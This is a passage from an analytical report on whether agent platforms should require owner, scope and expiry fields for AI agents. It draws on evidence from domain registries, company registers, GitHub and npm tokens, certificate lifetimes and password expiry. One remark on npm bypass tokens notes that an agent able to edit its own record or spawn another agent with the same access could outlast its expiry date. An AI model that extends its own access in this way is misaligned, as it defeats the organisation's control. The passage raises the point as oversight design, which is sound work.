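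If an old instance had a named owner, a security team could ask that person whether it was all right to change the setting, though the name alone wouldn't make the instance any safer.

None of these figures measures how many credentials were stolen. Version 2 also offers little protection against some newer attacks. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) describes malicious software that is hidden in code developers download and collects credentials from the metadata service. Once it is running on the instance, this software can open a session like any other program.

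### Old agents would need their own deadline

AWS and Microsoft both applied secure defaults to new customers, buckets or machines first, because changing existing ones might have broken something. An agent platform that checks for an owner only at creation would likewise miss the agents that already exist. If a company replaced a quarter of its agents every year, the check would cover 25% of them after one year, 44% after two and 58% after three. The agents left out would be the oldest, and their makers are the most likely to have left the company or changed roles.

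A check before an agent runs would apply to existing agents as well as new ones. That makes it more useful than a check at creation, but also much more disruptive on its first day, when every agent without an owner would stop. A platform could introduce the check more gently, as Microsoft did with a change for existing customers in 2022. Microsoft notified administrators, let them postpone the change briefly, and started with the customers least likely to have problems. It also let customers opt out altogether. A company that allowed this for agents would probably have to watch the exemptions closely.

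### Weak defaults last too

People also keep default settings that make them less safe. In 2026, Datadog found that 97% of organisations using Azure's AI services had kept a default that creates long-lived access keys with each new resource. Developers can use these keys even if nobody decided that they should. On Amazon's equivalent service, Bedrock, only 17% of organisations used long-lived keys. The two figures measure different things, since an Azure key can exist without anyone using it, but an attacker could still find an unused key.

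Default permissions show the same pattern. Datadog's 2024 study found that a third of virtual machines on Google Cloud had sensitive permissions because they used Google's default account, down from 37% a year earlier. The customers probably accepted the default without judging whether their machines needed that access, just as the finance manager took full access to the ledger because it was one click away.

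### Protecting people without asking them anything

The successful changes mostly removed a dangerous ability or added a protection. The table shows what each one asked of the user.

| Change | What the user had to supply | Main result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's automatic enrolment | A second proof at login | 50% fewer compromised accounts | Kim, for Google |
| Microsoft's security defaults | A registered device | 80% less compromise than among customers overall | Weinert, for Microsoft |
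| GitHub's requirement | A working second factor | Nearly 95% compliance; no figure for break-ins | GitHub |
| Office macro block | Nothing | About 66% less macro use; more attacks with other files | Proofpoint |
| AWS storage default | Nothing | Blocks on 79% of buckets, up from 73%; public share steady | Datadog |
| AWS metadata service | Nothing, unless old software needed updating | Old version refused by half of instances; no figure for thefts | Tafani-Dereeper, for Datadog |

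Even the login changes, which did require information from people, differ from an owner field. A developer who registers the wrong phone number with GitHub soon finds out, because the code never arrives. She also has to use the phone again later, which checks the number again. Nothing checks an owner field this way, so the invoice agent runs equally well with the right name, the name of someone who has left, or the name of a colleague who has never heard of it.

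A platform could make the owner field a little more like two-factor authentication by sending the named person a request and refusing to run the agent until they accept. This would catch cases where the named owner had never heard of the agent. Acceptance would show that the person had seen the request, but not that they understood the agent or would notice its later mistakes.

Of the three fields, an enforced scope is most like these cases. If a platform lets the invoice agent write only one kind of ledger entry, that limit works whether or not anyone is paying attention, just as it does when AWS blocks public access to a bucket. A scope that is declared but not enforced only provides information, and the evidence from macros and buckets doesn't support requiring one.

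AWS could choose one setting for every new bucket because few buckets need to be public, but no agent platform vendor knows which ledger entries a particular manufacturer's invoice agent has to write. A vendor could still start every agent with read-only permission and make the builder request anything more. In Copilot Studio, however, operations that change workplace data are on by default.

Expiry resembles these cases in that a platform can set a date and enforce it without any input from the builder. But a bucket that blocks public access still stores files, and a person who has registered a phone can still log in. An expiry date eventually stops the agent, even if it is working properly, and each renewal sets a new expiry date.

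## Whether required owner and scope declarations are true

Anyone who registers an internet domain name or sets up a company in Britain must say who they are. Both rules resemble a required owner field, and both have existed long enough for outsiders to check the answers. Those checks have mostly covered names and contact details, so there is much better evidence about declared owners than about declared scope.

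### Contact details for domain names

A business that wants a web address buys a domain name from a company called a registrar. The registrar's contract with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, requires it to collect the holder's name and contact details. For years anyone could look these up in a public directory called WHOIS.

In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office searched WHOIS for missing or obviously false names and addresses, and found them in nearly 5% of records. NORC's *Study of the Accuracy of WHOIS Registrant Contact Information* (2010), which ICANN commissioned, describes a much harder test, in which researchers at the University of Chicago tried to find the people named in 1,419 records. To pass, a record needed a deliverable postal address and independent evidence linking the name to it. The holder also had to confirm by phone that they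 had registered the domain and that every detail was right.

Only 22.8% of records passed in full, and 7.8% failed on every count. Allowing small errors and accepting any traceable holder raised the pass rate to 46.5%.

Some of the records in that 77% may have been true. In about a quarter of the records, the address was good and the researchers had found the holder or a link to the address, but they never got an interview, and many people avoid calls from survey companies. None of the 529 holders they interviewed denied registering the domain. More worryingly, for about a fifth of the records, the researchers could neither connect the name with the address nor trace the holder.

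Most of the errors seem to have come from carelessness or a wish for privacy. One woman had given the address of the person whose computer she was using. The most common error domain holders admitted to was not updating their details after moving. Some had so many domains that they weren't sure at first whether they had registered the one in question. An employee with 80 agents might well be similarly unsure whether a particular agent was theirs.

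The form caused some mistakes. It had separate name and address fields for four roles, and some people wrote "self" as the holder and then gave full details under "administrative contact". Microsoft's separate fields for an agent's sponsor and owner could confuse people in the same way.

The most accurate records belonged to privacy services, which put their own name in the directory in place of the customer's. NORC found that these services had no reason to hide their own details, but their records didn't identify the person using the domain. Similarly, if the manufacturer listed "IT Service Desk" as the owner of the invoice agent, the entry would be accurate, but the accounts team would still have to find somebody who understood the agent.

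### Stricter rules for registrars

NORC warned that if registrars only refused blank fields, people who had left them blank on purpose would enter something plausible but false. ICANN's 2013 contract made the domain holder's email address and phone number compulsory, but it also required registrars to check the format of contact details and to suspend a domain if its holder didn't respond in time to a complaint about inaccurate details.

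Many older domains were exempt from the new requirements, which allows a rough comparison. ICANN's *WHOIS Accuracy Reporting System (ARS) Phase 2 Cycle 6 Report* (2018) tested a sample of 12,000 records from January 2018. Email addresses worked for 93.9% of domains under the 2013 rules and 89.5% of exempt domains. Phone numbers worked for 60.2% and 59.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in email may also have little to do with the rules, because the exempt domains were older and their addresses had more time to go out of date.

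A valid format is weak evidence that a phone number works. Across all the domains, 92.1% of records had phone numbers in a valid format, but only 59.9% had numbers that worked. The table lists these figures with the results of the earlier audits. The tests covered different samples in different years, so only the general pattern is comparable.

| Test of a domain record | Share that passed | Source |
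|---|---|---|
| Name and address neither missing nor obviously false | About 95% | US Government Accountability Office, cited by NORC |
| Phone numbers in a valid format | 92.1% | ICANN |
| Phone numbers that work | 59.9% | ICANN |
| Holder traced and every detail confirmed | 22.8% | NORC |

A company that counts completed owner fields is using the test in the first row.

In 2018, 98% of domain registration records had at least one working email address or phone number, so a determined person could usually reach somebody, though not necessarily the holder. Domain Incite, a news site for the domain industry, noted that in an earlier round of the survey, software checked that postal addresses existed but nobody tested them by sending a letter.

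In that earlier round, 65% of records had contact details that all worked. By January 2018 the figure had fallen to 55.5%, mainly because fewer phone numbers worked. ICANN thought some holders or registrars might have changed or removed phone numbers before a European privacy law took effect that May. The decline happened while the share of domains under the stricter rules was growing.

Privacy law has also made domain registration records harder to audit. ICANN said in October 2023 that it had no legitimate purpose for requesting records to review their accuracy that outweighed the holders' privacy, according to a summary by the GNSO Council (2025), which develops policy for domains such as .com. Groups representing trademark owners say that most of the data is inaccurate, registrars reply that nobody has produced verifiable evidence, and neither side can settle the dispute. An employer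 could audit its agents' owners more easily, because it already has a staff directory and can phone its employees.

### Checking before the sale

When a check happens may matter as much as how strict it is. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) studied about 14,500 domains that criminals had registered for phishing, which uses fake websites to steal passwords. It also tested the sign-up process at 31 registrars. All 31 rejected a malformed email address, 26 sent a confirmation email, and only six checked that a phone number worked.

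The researchers then compared registrars and types of domain, allowing for price, payment methods and other differences. Checking an email address or phone number before the purchase was associated with 70% fewer malicious registrations. A small team advising the GNSO Council has since cited this result, without endorsing the study's methods, in a preliminary recommendation to re-examine how registrars verify their customers.

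ICANN, which paid for the research, stresses in *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) that the study found correlations and doesn't prove that checks reduce abuse. A registrar that phones its customers probably does other things to discourage criminals. Since most registrars sent confirmation emails, the estimate must also depend quite heavily on the few that did more or less than that.

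The criminals may also have gone elsewhere. Nosyk and colleagues cite earlier research on China's .cn domains, where spammers moved to other domains after the registry raised its minimum price and tightened its requirements. Driving criminals elsewhere is a success for one registrar but does little for the public.

Contact requirements haven't kept criminals out of the domain system as a whole. Rose and Aaron (2026) told ICANN in *Submission of Interisle research report* that security companies had already blocklisted 10% of the domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com.

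### Denmark's identity check

The largest improvement came in Denmark, which checked domain holders' names against official records and closed the domains of people who failed. In November 2017, 3,075 web shops with .dk addresses, or 6.73% of all active .dk shops, looked like scams, according to *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* by DIFO, the foundation responsible for Danish domains. DIFO's registry, now called Punktum dk, began making Danish holders log in with their national digital identity and looked them up in the population or business register. It assessed foreign holders for risk and demanded documents from those it considered doubtful.

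By the end of March 2018, the share of suspected scam shops had fallen to 1.03%. After the rules for foreign customers were tightened further, about 50 remained, or 0.12%, according to DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*. Holders who could not or would not prove their identity lost their domains.

These are before-and-after figures from the organisation that ran the checks, and they count shops that looked suspicious to an analyst. But a fall from 3,075 to about 50 is too large and too quick to attribute to chance, and a shop can't trade from a domain that has been closed. The improvement also seems to have lasted, since Punktum dk reported more recently that only 7 of more than 3,500 domains on Danish blocking lists were .dk domains.

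Looking someone up in an official register isn't always enough to prevent abuse. ICANN notes that China's .cn domains also require identity checks and remain among the most abused. It attributes the difference to how well each registry carries out its policy and to wider circumstances. That explanation is plausible but hard to test with two countries.

The Danish case is the best evidence in favour of a run gate that applies to existing agents, because the registry didn't exempt old domains and could apply a sanction itself. But it was trying to get rid of fraudsters, who often need to stay anonymous. The finance manager would willingly have proved who she was on 1 March, and the agent would still have had the same access to the ledger.

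### Who controls a British company

From 2016, British companies had to tell Companies House, the official registrar, who ultimately controlled them. At first the registrar hardly checked the answers. An early analysis by Global Witness, a campaign group, found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, including one not yet born. Open Ownership's *Learning the lessons from the UK's public beneficial ownership register* reports that 2,160 people gave 2016 as their year of birth, presumably because they typed the current year by mistake, and that another person's was listed as 9988.

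Companies House responded by adding a prompt for anyone whose date of birth made them younger than 16 or older than 100. It also planned to replace the free-text country box with a list. These were sensible fixes, but there was only about one owner listed as a toddler for every thousand companies on the register, and removing those entries couldn't show whether the believable names were true.

Later work by Global Witness looked for suspicious patterns among those believable names and found 6,711 companies whose declared owner controlled more than 100 companies, which suggests that many of these owners were standing in for someone else. Another 336,224 companies said they had no controlling owner. The law allows this if nobody holds more than 25%, so some of those answers were surely correct, but people who don't want to give a name can also claim the exemption. Open Ownership reports that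 267 declared owners appeared to match people disqualified from running companies. Those matches relied on name and month and year of birth, so some could be coincidences.

Britain made identity checks compulsory on 18 November 2025. A new company can't be formed until its directors have verified their identity, and existing directors had up to a year to do so, depending on when their company's annual statement was due. At the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of controlling owners had reported a verified identity, though many weren't yet due (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). By 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirement, and 11.4% were on what the registrar called a route towards compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*).

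To enforce identity verification, Companies House sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement*. The register had 5.5 million companies. The first court cases against directors who hadn't verified their identities followed, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). An agent platform could send fewer letters because it can stop the agent from running.

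The checks corrected some records. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for controlling owners, compared with more than 12 million verified appointments. These figures don't give an error rate, because confirming someone's identity doesn't test everything else in the record. They also don't show how many companies still name the wrong person.

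An identity check can confirm that a named director is a real person without showing that they control the company. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) describes people, often recruited through Facebook, who lend their names as directors of companies they don't control. It predicted that identity checks would lead fraudsters to recruit more of them. Companies House's figures can't show whether this has happened, because they count a recruited director who passes the check as a successful verification.

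False owner declarations within a company would usually be innocent. A team might list its newest member as the owner of every agent because the platform requires a name, and she might agree without knowing what any of them does. Checking the staff directory would confirm only that she works there. A platform could at least borrow Global Witness's method and flag anyone who is listed as the owner of an unusual number of agents.

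### Owner tags on cloud resources

Companies already use something very like an owner field for the servers and databases they rent from Amazon or Microsoft. Staff attach a tag to each resource, which is a label with a name and a value, such as "owner: finance", so that others know whom to ask about it or bill for it.

Both cloud services can make the tag compulsory. On AWS, an administrator can write a policy that rejects any request to create a server without an "owner" tag. Azure has a similar policy setting called "deny". Anyone who tries to create an untagged database gets an error message instead, as would a builder who tried to create an agent without an owner on a platform that required one.

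An administrator can also limit the tag to a list of approved values, which would exclude "asdf". But the tag is only text, so unless the company connects it to the staff directory, it will keep the finance manager's name after she leaves, and the server will keep running. A developer who creates servers from a template may copy the template author's name onto every one.

A high tagging rate on a company's new servers would therefore mainly show that the policy was switched on. To find out whether the tags were true, the company would have to contact the people named in them, as NORC did.

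### A written scope and an enforced one

The audits of domains and companies checked whether people were who they said they were. They did not measure how often statements about what software will do are false, so the case for checking an agent's declared scope depends on how such declarations work.

Phone apps have some declarations that only describe what the app does and others that restrict it. Apple requires developers to state what data an app collects, and shows their answers to users as a privacy label. Google has a similar form. The developer supplies the answers, and the label doesn't itself prevent the app from collecting other data. Android's permission list does restrict the app. If a developer doesn't list access to contacts, Android blocks the app from reading them.

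An enforced scope is likely to be wide enough for the task but can easily be far too wide. A developer who leaves out a needed permission soon finds out because part of the app stops working, but extra permissions break nothing, so nobody complains about them. If a scope is written down but not enforced, errors in either direction break nothing, so it may be too narrow, too broad or out of date.

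Suppose the manufacturer compares what the finance manager wrote in the invoice agent's scope field with what the ledger and other systems let the agent do, and with what their logs show it did over three months. In this invented example, the agent also has an email account.

| Action | Declared | Allowed | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post invoice entries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
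| Post year-end corrections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change suppliers' bank details | No | Yes | No |
| Email suppliers about missing orders | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent can change the bank details, but nobody said it should and it never has, so the company can remove that permission with little risk. The emails show that the declaration is false, and the owner has to decide whether to add them to the scope or stop them. The right choice isn't obvious, because suppliers may have come to rely on the emails.

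A platform shouldn't remove every unused permission automatically, because some, like the one for the year-end corrections, are needed only at certain times. Three months of logs from the spring can't show what an agent will need in December. The written scope is useful here even though it enforces nothing, because the reviewer can see from it that somebody expects to need the permission later.

This comparison needs logs that identify the agent and the kind of action. If several agents share one account, or the ledger records only "entry changed", nobody can fill in the last column. The declared scope also needs to be more specific than "finance support", because that phrase would cover all five rows.

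### Designs that would keep the records usable

Choosing the owner from a live staff directory is better than typing a name. The strongest evidence for this comes from Denmark, where DIFO measured a fall in suspected scams after it checked people against official registers. This suggests, but doesn't show, that a staff directory would make agent records more accurate. The inference is fairly safe for made-up and misspelled names, but a directory wouldn't help when the named owner is a real colleague who has nothing to do with the agent, or a builder whom the platform names automatically and who never notices.

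In those cases the named person needs to accept the role, and the results of Nosyk and colleagues suggest asking them before the agent first runs. The new owner could also be asked to pick from a short list the system the agent can change, such as the ledger or the travel-booking system. Someone who can't pick the right one probably shouldn't accept the role. Nobody appears to have tested a question like this, and owners might learn to guess. Until the person confirms, the record could show the owner as "unconfirmed", much as Companies House plans to annotate its public register where people have missed the deadline to verify.

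The record also has to be updated when an owner leaves or changes jobs. In NORC's interviews, out-of-date details were the most common error admitted by people whose details had been correct at first. The platform should therefore prompt an update when the company's staff records change. When the finance manager resigned, it could have asked her to nominate a successor before her last day, and asked that person to confirm. A move to the sales department should start the same process. The need for updates is well documented, but the benefit of automating them is inferred and depends on human resources recording the change promptly.

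Comparing declared scope with logs has the least direct evidence behind it. Its main advantages are that it doesn't rely on anyone's honesty or memory and that it can reveal both false descriptions and excessive permissions. A company could start with the agents that can move money or change customer records, where a discrepancy is worth the time to investigate.

A company can test whichever design it chooses with little effort by phoning the listed owners of 100 randomly chosen agents each year. If half of them knew what their agent did and could stop it, the share among all the company's agents would probably be between 40% and 60%.

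## What forced expiry does

An expiry date stops the agent unless somebody acts, whereas a wrong name in the owner field can go unnoticed for years. Software developers, website operators and office workers have a good deal of experience with compulsory expiry, though agent platforms have little. In one case, the company that imposed the expiry dates later backed down.

### GitHub's retreat

GitHub lets a developer create a personal access token, which a program can use instead of her password to read or change code in her name. The original kind, now called "classic", gave access to every code project she could open herself and could last forever. GitHub's *Expiration options for personal access tokens* (2021) announced an optional end date. She could also regenerate an expired token with the same properties without having to reconsider anything.

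In October 2022 GitHub introduced "fine-grained" tokens, which required two of the proposed rule's three fields. According to GitHub's *Introducing fine-grained personal access tokens*, each token had to be limited to a specific organisation or account and had to expire. Developers could choose from more than 50 permissions and make a token that could only read bug reports. GitHub argued that stolen credentials cause more data breaches than anything else and that nobody can protect credentials perfectly, so each one should give as little access as possible.

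Developers began complaining about expiry immediately in GitHub's own feedback thread, *[Feedback tracking] Fine-grained personal access tokens*. One asked for tokens that never expire, for automated builds. Another objected that "I can't set it and forget it", argued that a tightly limited token carried no risk, and predicted that people would find trivial ways to reissue tokens. But another commenter defended expiry, having found old tokens still active months or years after creating them.

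In October 2024 GitHub let developers create fine-grained tokens without an end date for personal projects. According to GitHub, developers had said they needed this option before they could give up classic tokens. Compulsory expiry on the safer fine-grained tokens had apparently kept some developers on classic tokens with far wider access and no end date, though GitHub didn't say how many developers this affected.

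By contrast, a fine-grained token used on an organisation's code had to expire within 366 days by default, and administrators could shorten or remove the limit. They could also set a limit for classic tokens, which otherwise have none. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* warns that people find out their token breaks the limit when their program's requests fail.

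Fine-grained tokens became generally available in March 2025 with the 366-day default still in place. GitHub said users had requested compulsory expiry policies during the preview. It seems that some of the people responsible for company code wanted end dates, while many of the developers who had to renew the tokens wanted the end dates removed.

GitHub never relaxed the requirement to limit what a fine-grained token can reach. A developer sets those limits once but has to renew the token each time it expires, which may be why users objected more strongly to expiry. An agent platform that required an owner, a scope and an expiry date could expect most objections to be about expiry too.

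### npm's harder line

GitHub also runs npm, the registry where JavaScript developers share packages of code. In September 2025 attackers put malware into 18 packages maintained by one developer, Josh Junon. A week later a worm called Shai-Hulud compromised 195 packages, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. The worm stole credentials from infected computers and used them to publish infected versions of more packages.

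GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* proposed limiting tokens that can publish packages to seven days. After hearing from maintainers, GitHub made seven days the default and 90 the maximum, according to its *Strengthening npm security* (2025). The default had been 30 days, with no maximum. GitHub then applied the cap to existing tokens by moving any later expiry date to 3 February 2026, and in December 2025 it revoked npm's classic tokens.

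*npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens* (Gooding, 2026) reports that after the change, publishing pipelines broke, error messages were unclear, and some developers had to log in every two hours just to install private packages. Adam Jones, a maintainer, pointed out that people with dozens or hundreds of packages often had to replace tokens one project at a time. Within days, npm extended login sessions from two hours to twelve (npm, 2025).

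Some of these problems had causes other than expiry. One developer reported in npm's discussion thread that their release process had failed because npm had renamed a field in its list of tokens. GitHub also released the command-line tool for managing the new tokens on the same day it revoked the old ones. Shorter lifetimes would presumably have caused less trouble with more notice and working tools.

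People who couldn't change their publishing system had to remember when their tokens expired. CircleCI, which runs automated builds, advised its customers to set a reminder to replace each token before the 90 days were up. One customer called the work a chore. Dotenvx (2025) offered to replace tokens automatically so that publishing "works indefinitely", even after the departure of an employee who knew the old token. Shopify had built a similar system for its GitHub tokens.

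Replacing a token automatically is a reasonable way to protect it from theft. But it also means that nobody has to renew the token by hand, which is when they might have asked whether the publishing job was still needed.

### A token that could replace itself

When npm began requiring a second login step for new publishing tokens, it added an option to bypass that step for automated work. The option was off by default (GitHub, *npm security update*, 2025).

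A thief who stole one of these bypass tokens could use it to create more tokens or add a new maintainer to a package, and so keep access after the stolen token expired. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July that the tokens would lose these powers. The restriction has since taken effect, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*.

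From around January 2027, bypass tokens will no longer be able to publish directly either. A program can still prepare a release, but a maintainer must approve it with a second login step before anyone can download it. GitHub calls this staged publishing.

An agent platform would need a similar restriction. If the invoice agent's credentials let it edit its own record or create another agent with the same access, the expiry date would work only if the agent never did either.

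### Would shorter lifetimes have stopped the attacks?

*Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan* (Gooding, 2025) quotes Jordan Harband, a maintainer who doubted that short token lifetimes would have prevented any real incident. He said most compromises involve either a maintainer who has turned malicious or a token stolen very recently.

Simple arithmetic supports him for fast attacks. Suppose a thief copies a token at a random point in its life and uses it after a delay shorter than the token's lifetime. The chance that the token has expired by then is the delay divided by the lifetime.

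| Token lifetime | Chance it has expired after 6 hours | Chance it has expired after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | 100% |
| 7 days | 4% | 100% |
| 90 days | 0.3% | 33% |
| 366 days | 0.07% | 8% |

Even a seven-day token gives almost no protection against a worm that uses what it steals within hours. But GitHub warns in *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) that attackers can keep some stolen tokens and begin a new campaign weeks or months later. Tokens with the seven-day default would have expired by then, as would some with the 90-day maximum.

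A March 2026 attack on Axios, another npm package, fits Harband's description. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers published malicious versions with a long-lived token, several months after npm introduced its 90-day cap. But they had also taken control of the lead maintainer's computer, according to VPNCentral's *Axios npm compromise traced to targeted social engineering attack, maintainer says*. With that access, they could probably have used even a token he had created that morning.

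Axios had partly adopted a safer method called trusted publishing, in which the build service proves its identity to npm and receives a credential for that one job. But Axios's publishing process still supplied an old-style token, and npm used the token when it received both. A company that gives its agents short-lived credentials should check that it has removed the old ones.

Short lifetimes may also lead developers to create broader tokens. Eric Cornelissen, who already used short-lived tokens, told GitHub that his biggest frustration was having to re-enter the same settings each time. He expected many developers to give a token access to everything instead of listing packages one by one. If the finance manager had to rebuild the invoice agent's permissions every three months, she might ask for full ledger access to save time. Copying the old settings would save her that work, but then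 she would have no reason to review them.

### Certificates that expire by design

A website certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. When the certificate expires, browsers warn visitors away and programs will not connect.

The nonprofit issuer Let's Encrypt has offered free certificates with a 90-day term since 2015. In *Why ninety-day lifetimes for certificates?*, its executive director, Aas (2015), explained that a short term limits the damage from a stolen key or a certificate issued by mistake, and encourages website operators to automate renewal. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* adds that 90 days was still long enough for people to renew by hand.

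CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum certificate term much further, from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The first step, to 200 days, took effect in March 2026. Certificate issuers approved the ballot in April 2025 by 25 votes to none, with five abstentions, and all four browser makers that voted were in favour.

The argument in the ballot applies quite well to an agent's record. A certificate is correct when it is issued and becomes less reliable over time, because domains change hands and companies change suppliers. The issuer can cancel a certificate early, but somebody has to notice the problem and the cancellation has to reach browsers. Expiry doesn't depend on either. The invoice agent's owner field was also correct at first and later became wrong, and nobody was in a position to report it.

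*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) measured the problem the ballot was meant to reduce by following certificates that were still valid after their domain names had lapsed. Servers kept presenting about a third of them, or 215,000, for at least 60 days. In about 7,300 cases, someone else had since registered the name, and the median server kept presenting the old certificate for 49 days after the new registration. An attacker able to send visitors to such a server could have impersonated the new owner.

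Under the 2029 rules, an issuer may rely on a domain check up to ten days old and then issue a certificate for 47 days. No certificate could remain valid more than 57 days after the last check, so all 215,000 would have expired sooner than they did. This would have reduced exposure, though the study doesn't show how many of the certificates were misused.

### When renewal fails

Aas predicted that once operators had automated renewal, short certificate terms would be no less convenient than long ones. He was probably right for most websites on most days, but automation can break, and operators may not know until the certificate expires.

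MIT's professional courses site went down for an hour on 3 June 2026 because its certificate had failed to renew. *MIX XPro Outage #7* (Patti, 2026) records that an alert arrived at once but showed only that the site was returning errors. Forty-nine minutes passed before a colleague asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to search the logs, and Claude traced the fault to a stale renewal request.

Even a company that issues certificates can fail to renew its own on time. The issuer Certainly left expired certificates on its test websites for 23 days that same month, according to djeffery in *Expired certificates on "Valid" and "Revoked" test websites*. An update had broken the renewal software, and a wrong setting had suppressed the alert that should have revealed the failure.

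Other companies had outages that summer too. Lucidworks' *SaaS Platform User Interface and Signals Beacon Disruption* (2026) reports that an expired certificate stopped the search company from collecting clients' usage data for just over an hour, and that the company can't recover the data. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) describes a Microsoft 365 outage on 31 August in which the error messages pointed to an expired certificate.

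In a survey by DigiCert (2026), more than a third of organisations had had an outage from an expired certificate in the past year, and nearly a quarter put the cost of their most significant certificate incident above $250,000. DigiCert sells certificates and software for managing them, so it has a reason to publicise such figures, and a firm's worst incident costs much more than its typical one. Still, the earlier break-even calculation assumed that each wrongful stoppage would cost $1,000 and that prevented losses would total $50,000 a year. One $250,000 stoppage would cancel five years of prevented losses.

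### Compulsory password changes

Many employers used to make staff choose a new password every few months so that a stolen one would soon be useless.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), using old accounts at a university that had required a password change every three months. They recovered many of the successive passwords for each account and wrote a program that guessed the next one from the one before. The program worked because people make small, regular changes, such as turning "Autumn7" into "Autumn8". For 17% of the 7,752 accounts, it needed fewer than five guesses. An attacker who had also stolen the encrypted password file could find the new password for 41% of accounts within three seconds each.

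NIST, the US standards agency, once encouraged regular password changes. In 2017 it advised against requiring them, and the 2025 revision of its guidelines prohibits the requirement in systems that follow the guidelines. NIST reasoned that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them. It still calls for a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

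NIST's reversal isn't a good argument against expiry dates for agents, because an owner's name becomes less reliable as people change jobs, while a strong password that nobody has stolen doesn't weaken with age. The password study is more useful as a warning about how to design renewals. If a platform made the finance manager write a new purpose statement every three months, she would probably just change a word or two of the old one. It would be better to show her the existing statement beside a list of what the agent has done since the last renewal, and ask whether she still wants it to run.

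NIST's exception for stolen passwords also suggests renewing some agents after certain events as well as on a set date. For example, the platform could prompt for a renewal decision when an agent gains access to another system. October's change to the tax codes could also have triggered one, but only if someone had reported the change to the platform.

### Renewal by a program or by a person

Expiry can protect against two different problems, theft and neglect, and they call for opposite ways of renewing.

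Credentials have to expire quickly, preferably within hours, so that stolen ones become useless. Nobody can renew hundreds of credentials by hand that often, so a program has to do it. But to catch a neglected agent, a person has to decide whether it should continue. A program that renewed every credential automatically would keep the invoice agent running long after the finance manager had left.

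GitHub recommends that developers use GitHub Apps for long-term automation. These are accounts for software that aren't tied to a person who may leave. This prevents a useful program from failing when someone resigns, but it also means that a resignation no longer draws attention to a program nobody needs.

Certificates show that the conflict is only partial. An automated renewal still fails if the applicant can't show control of the domain, and issuers are making that check more frequent. In *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, Let's Encrypt plans to cut how long it can rely on an earlier check from 30 days to seven hours by 2028. Automated renewal can therefore check any fact that a computer can look up. For an agent, it could check whether the owner still works at the company and in which department, but not whether the company still needs its invoices matched this way.

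A platform could therefore combine automatic renewal with periodic human approval. The invoice agent's credential would last an hour, and a program would renew it only if the owner was still in the staff directory and a person had approved the agent within the past three months. One contributor to GitHub's feedback thread proposed a broadly similar system, in which GitHub would replace the tokens itself and users would get regular reminders of which programs they had chosen to trust. Reminders alone wouldn't stop an orphaned agent, so the three-month approval would have to lapse if nobody answered.

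The table of stolen tokens can also help set the length of that approval. If owners leave at random points in a 90-day term and trouble starts a month after they leave, a third of their agents will have stopped in time. A 30-day term would stop all of them, but owners would have three times as many renewals to miss.

If owners miss one renewal in fifty for agents the company still needs, the chance that such an agent is wrongly shut off at least once in a year is 2% with annual terms, 8% with quarterly terms, 22% with monthly terms and 65% with weekly terms. The break-even calculation assumed 2% and showed a $20,000 gain. At 8%, with everything else unchanged, that would become a loss of about $40,000.

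The miss rate might fall, because people could get better with practice. In a Let's Encrypt forum discussion, *Maximum (and minimum) certificate lifetimes?*, a supporter of 90-day certificates argued that people do a task better when they do it six times a year rather than once, and are more likely to set reminders and arrange cover for holidays. This is plausible for somebody with one certificate, but it seems less likely for an employee with 80 agents, who may mainly get used to clicking "renew" without reviewing each one.

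### Fixed dates and inactivity

An alternative is to stop only what has fallen out of use. GitHub automatically removes personal access tokens that nobody has used for a year, and Microsoft has an optional policy that disables inactive agents. Inactivity rules rarely stop something people need, so they annoy hardly anyone, but they miss an agent that no longer has an owner and still runs every night.

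The platform could instead respond to the owner's inactivity, for instance by suspending an agent when its owner hasn't signed in for 30 days. The table compares how these rules would handle three things that might have happened to the finance manager in early September, just after she renewed the agent for three months.

| Rule | She leaves the company | She moves to sales | She takes six weeks' leave |
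|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, renewed by a person | Stops on 1 December | Stops on 1 December unless she renews it out of habit | Keeps running |
| Fixed date, renewed automatically | Never stops | Never stops | Keeps running |
| Agent unused for 90 days | Never stops | Never stops | Keeps running |
| Owner absent for 30 days | Stops in early October | Never stops | Stops wrongly in early October |

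Suspending an agent when its owner becomes inactive works fastest when the owner leaves the company, but it can't detect an owner who moves to another team, such as sales, and it also suspends agents whose owners are on a long holiday. A company could avoid the holiday problem by asking a backup owner before suspending the agent. A fixed expiry date is slower, but it is the only one of these rules that prompts anyone to check whether an owner who is still at the company is still the right one.

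### A stoppage at quarter-end

Suppose the manufacturer ends every agent's term on the last day of a quarter. The finance manager leaves in early September and the renewal notices go to her closed mailbox, so the invoice agent stops on 30 September, just as the accounts team is closing the books.

If the agent normally matches 60 invoices a night and nobody notices for three nights that it has expired, the team has 180 to match by hand. At five minutes each, that is 15 hours of work in the busiest week of the quarter. If some invoices miss the deadline, the company's costs for the quarter will look lower than they were. The shared expiry date also means every owner has to renew at once, as many npm publishers had to before 3 February 2026, so the IT department would get all their questions in the same week.

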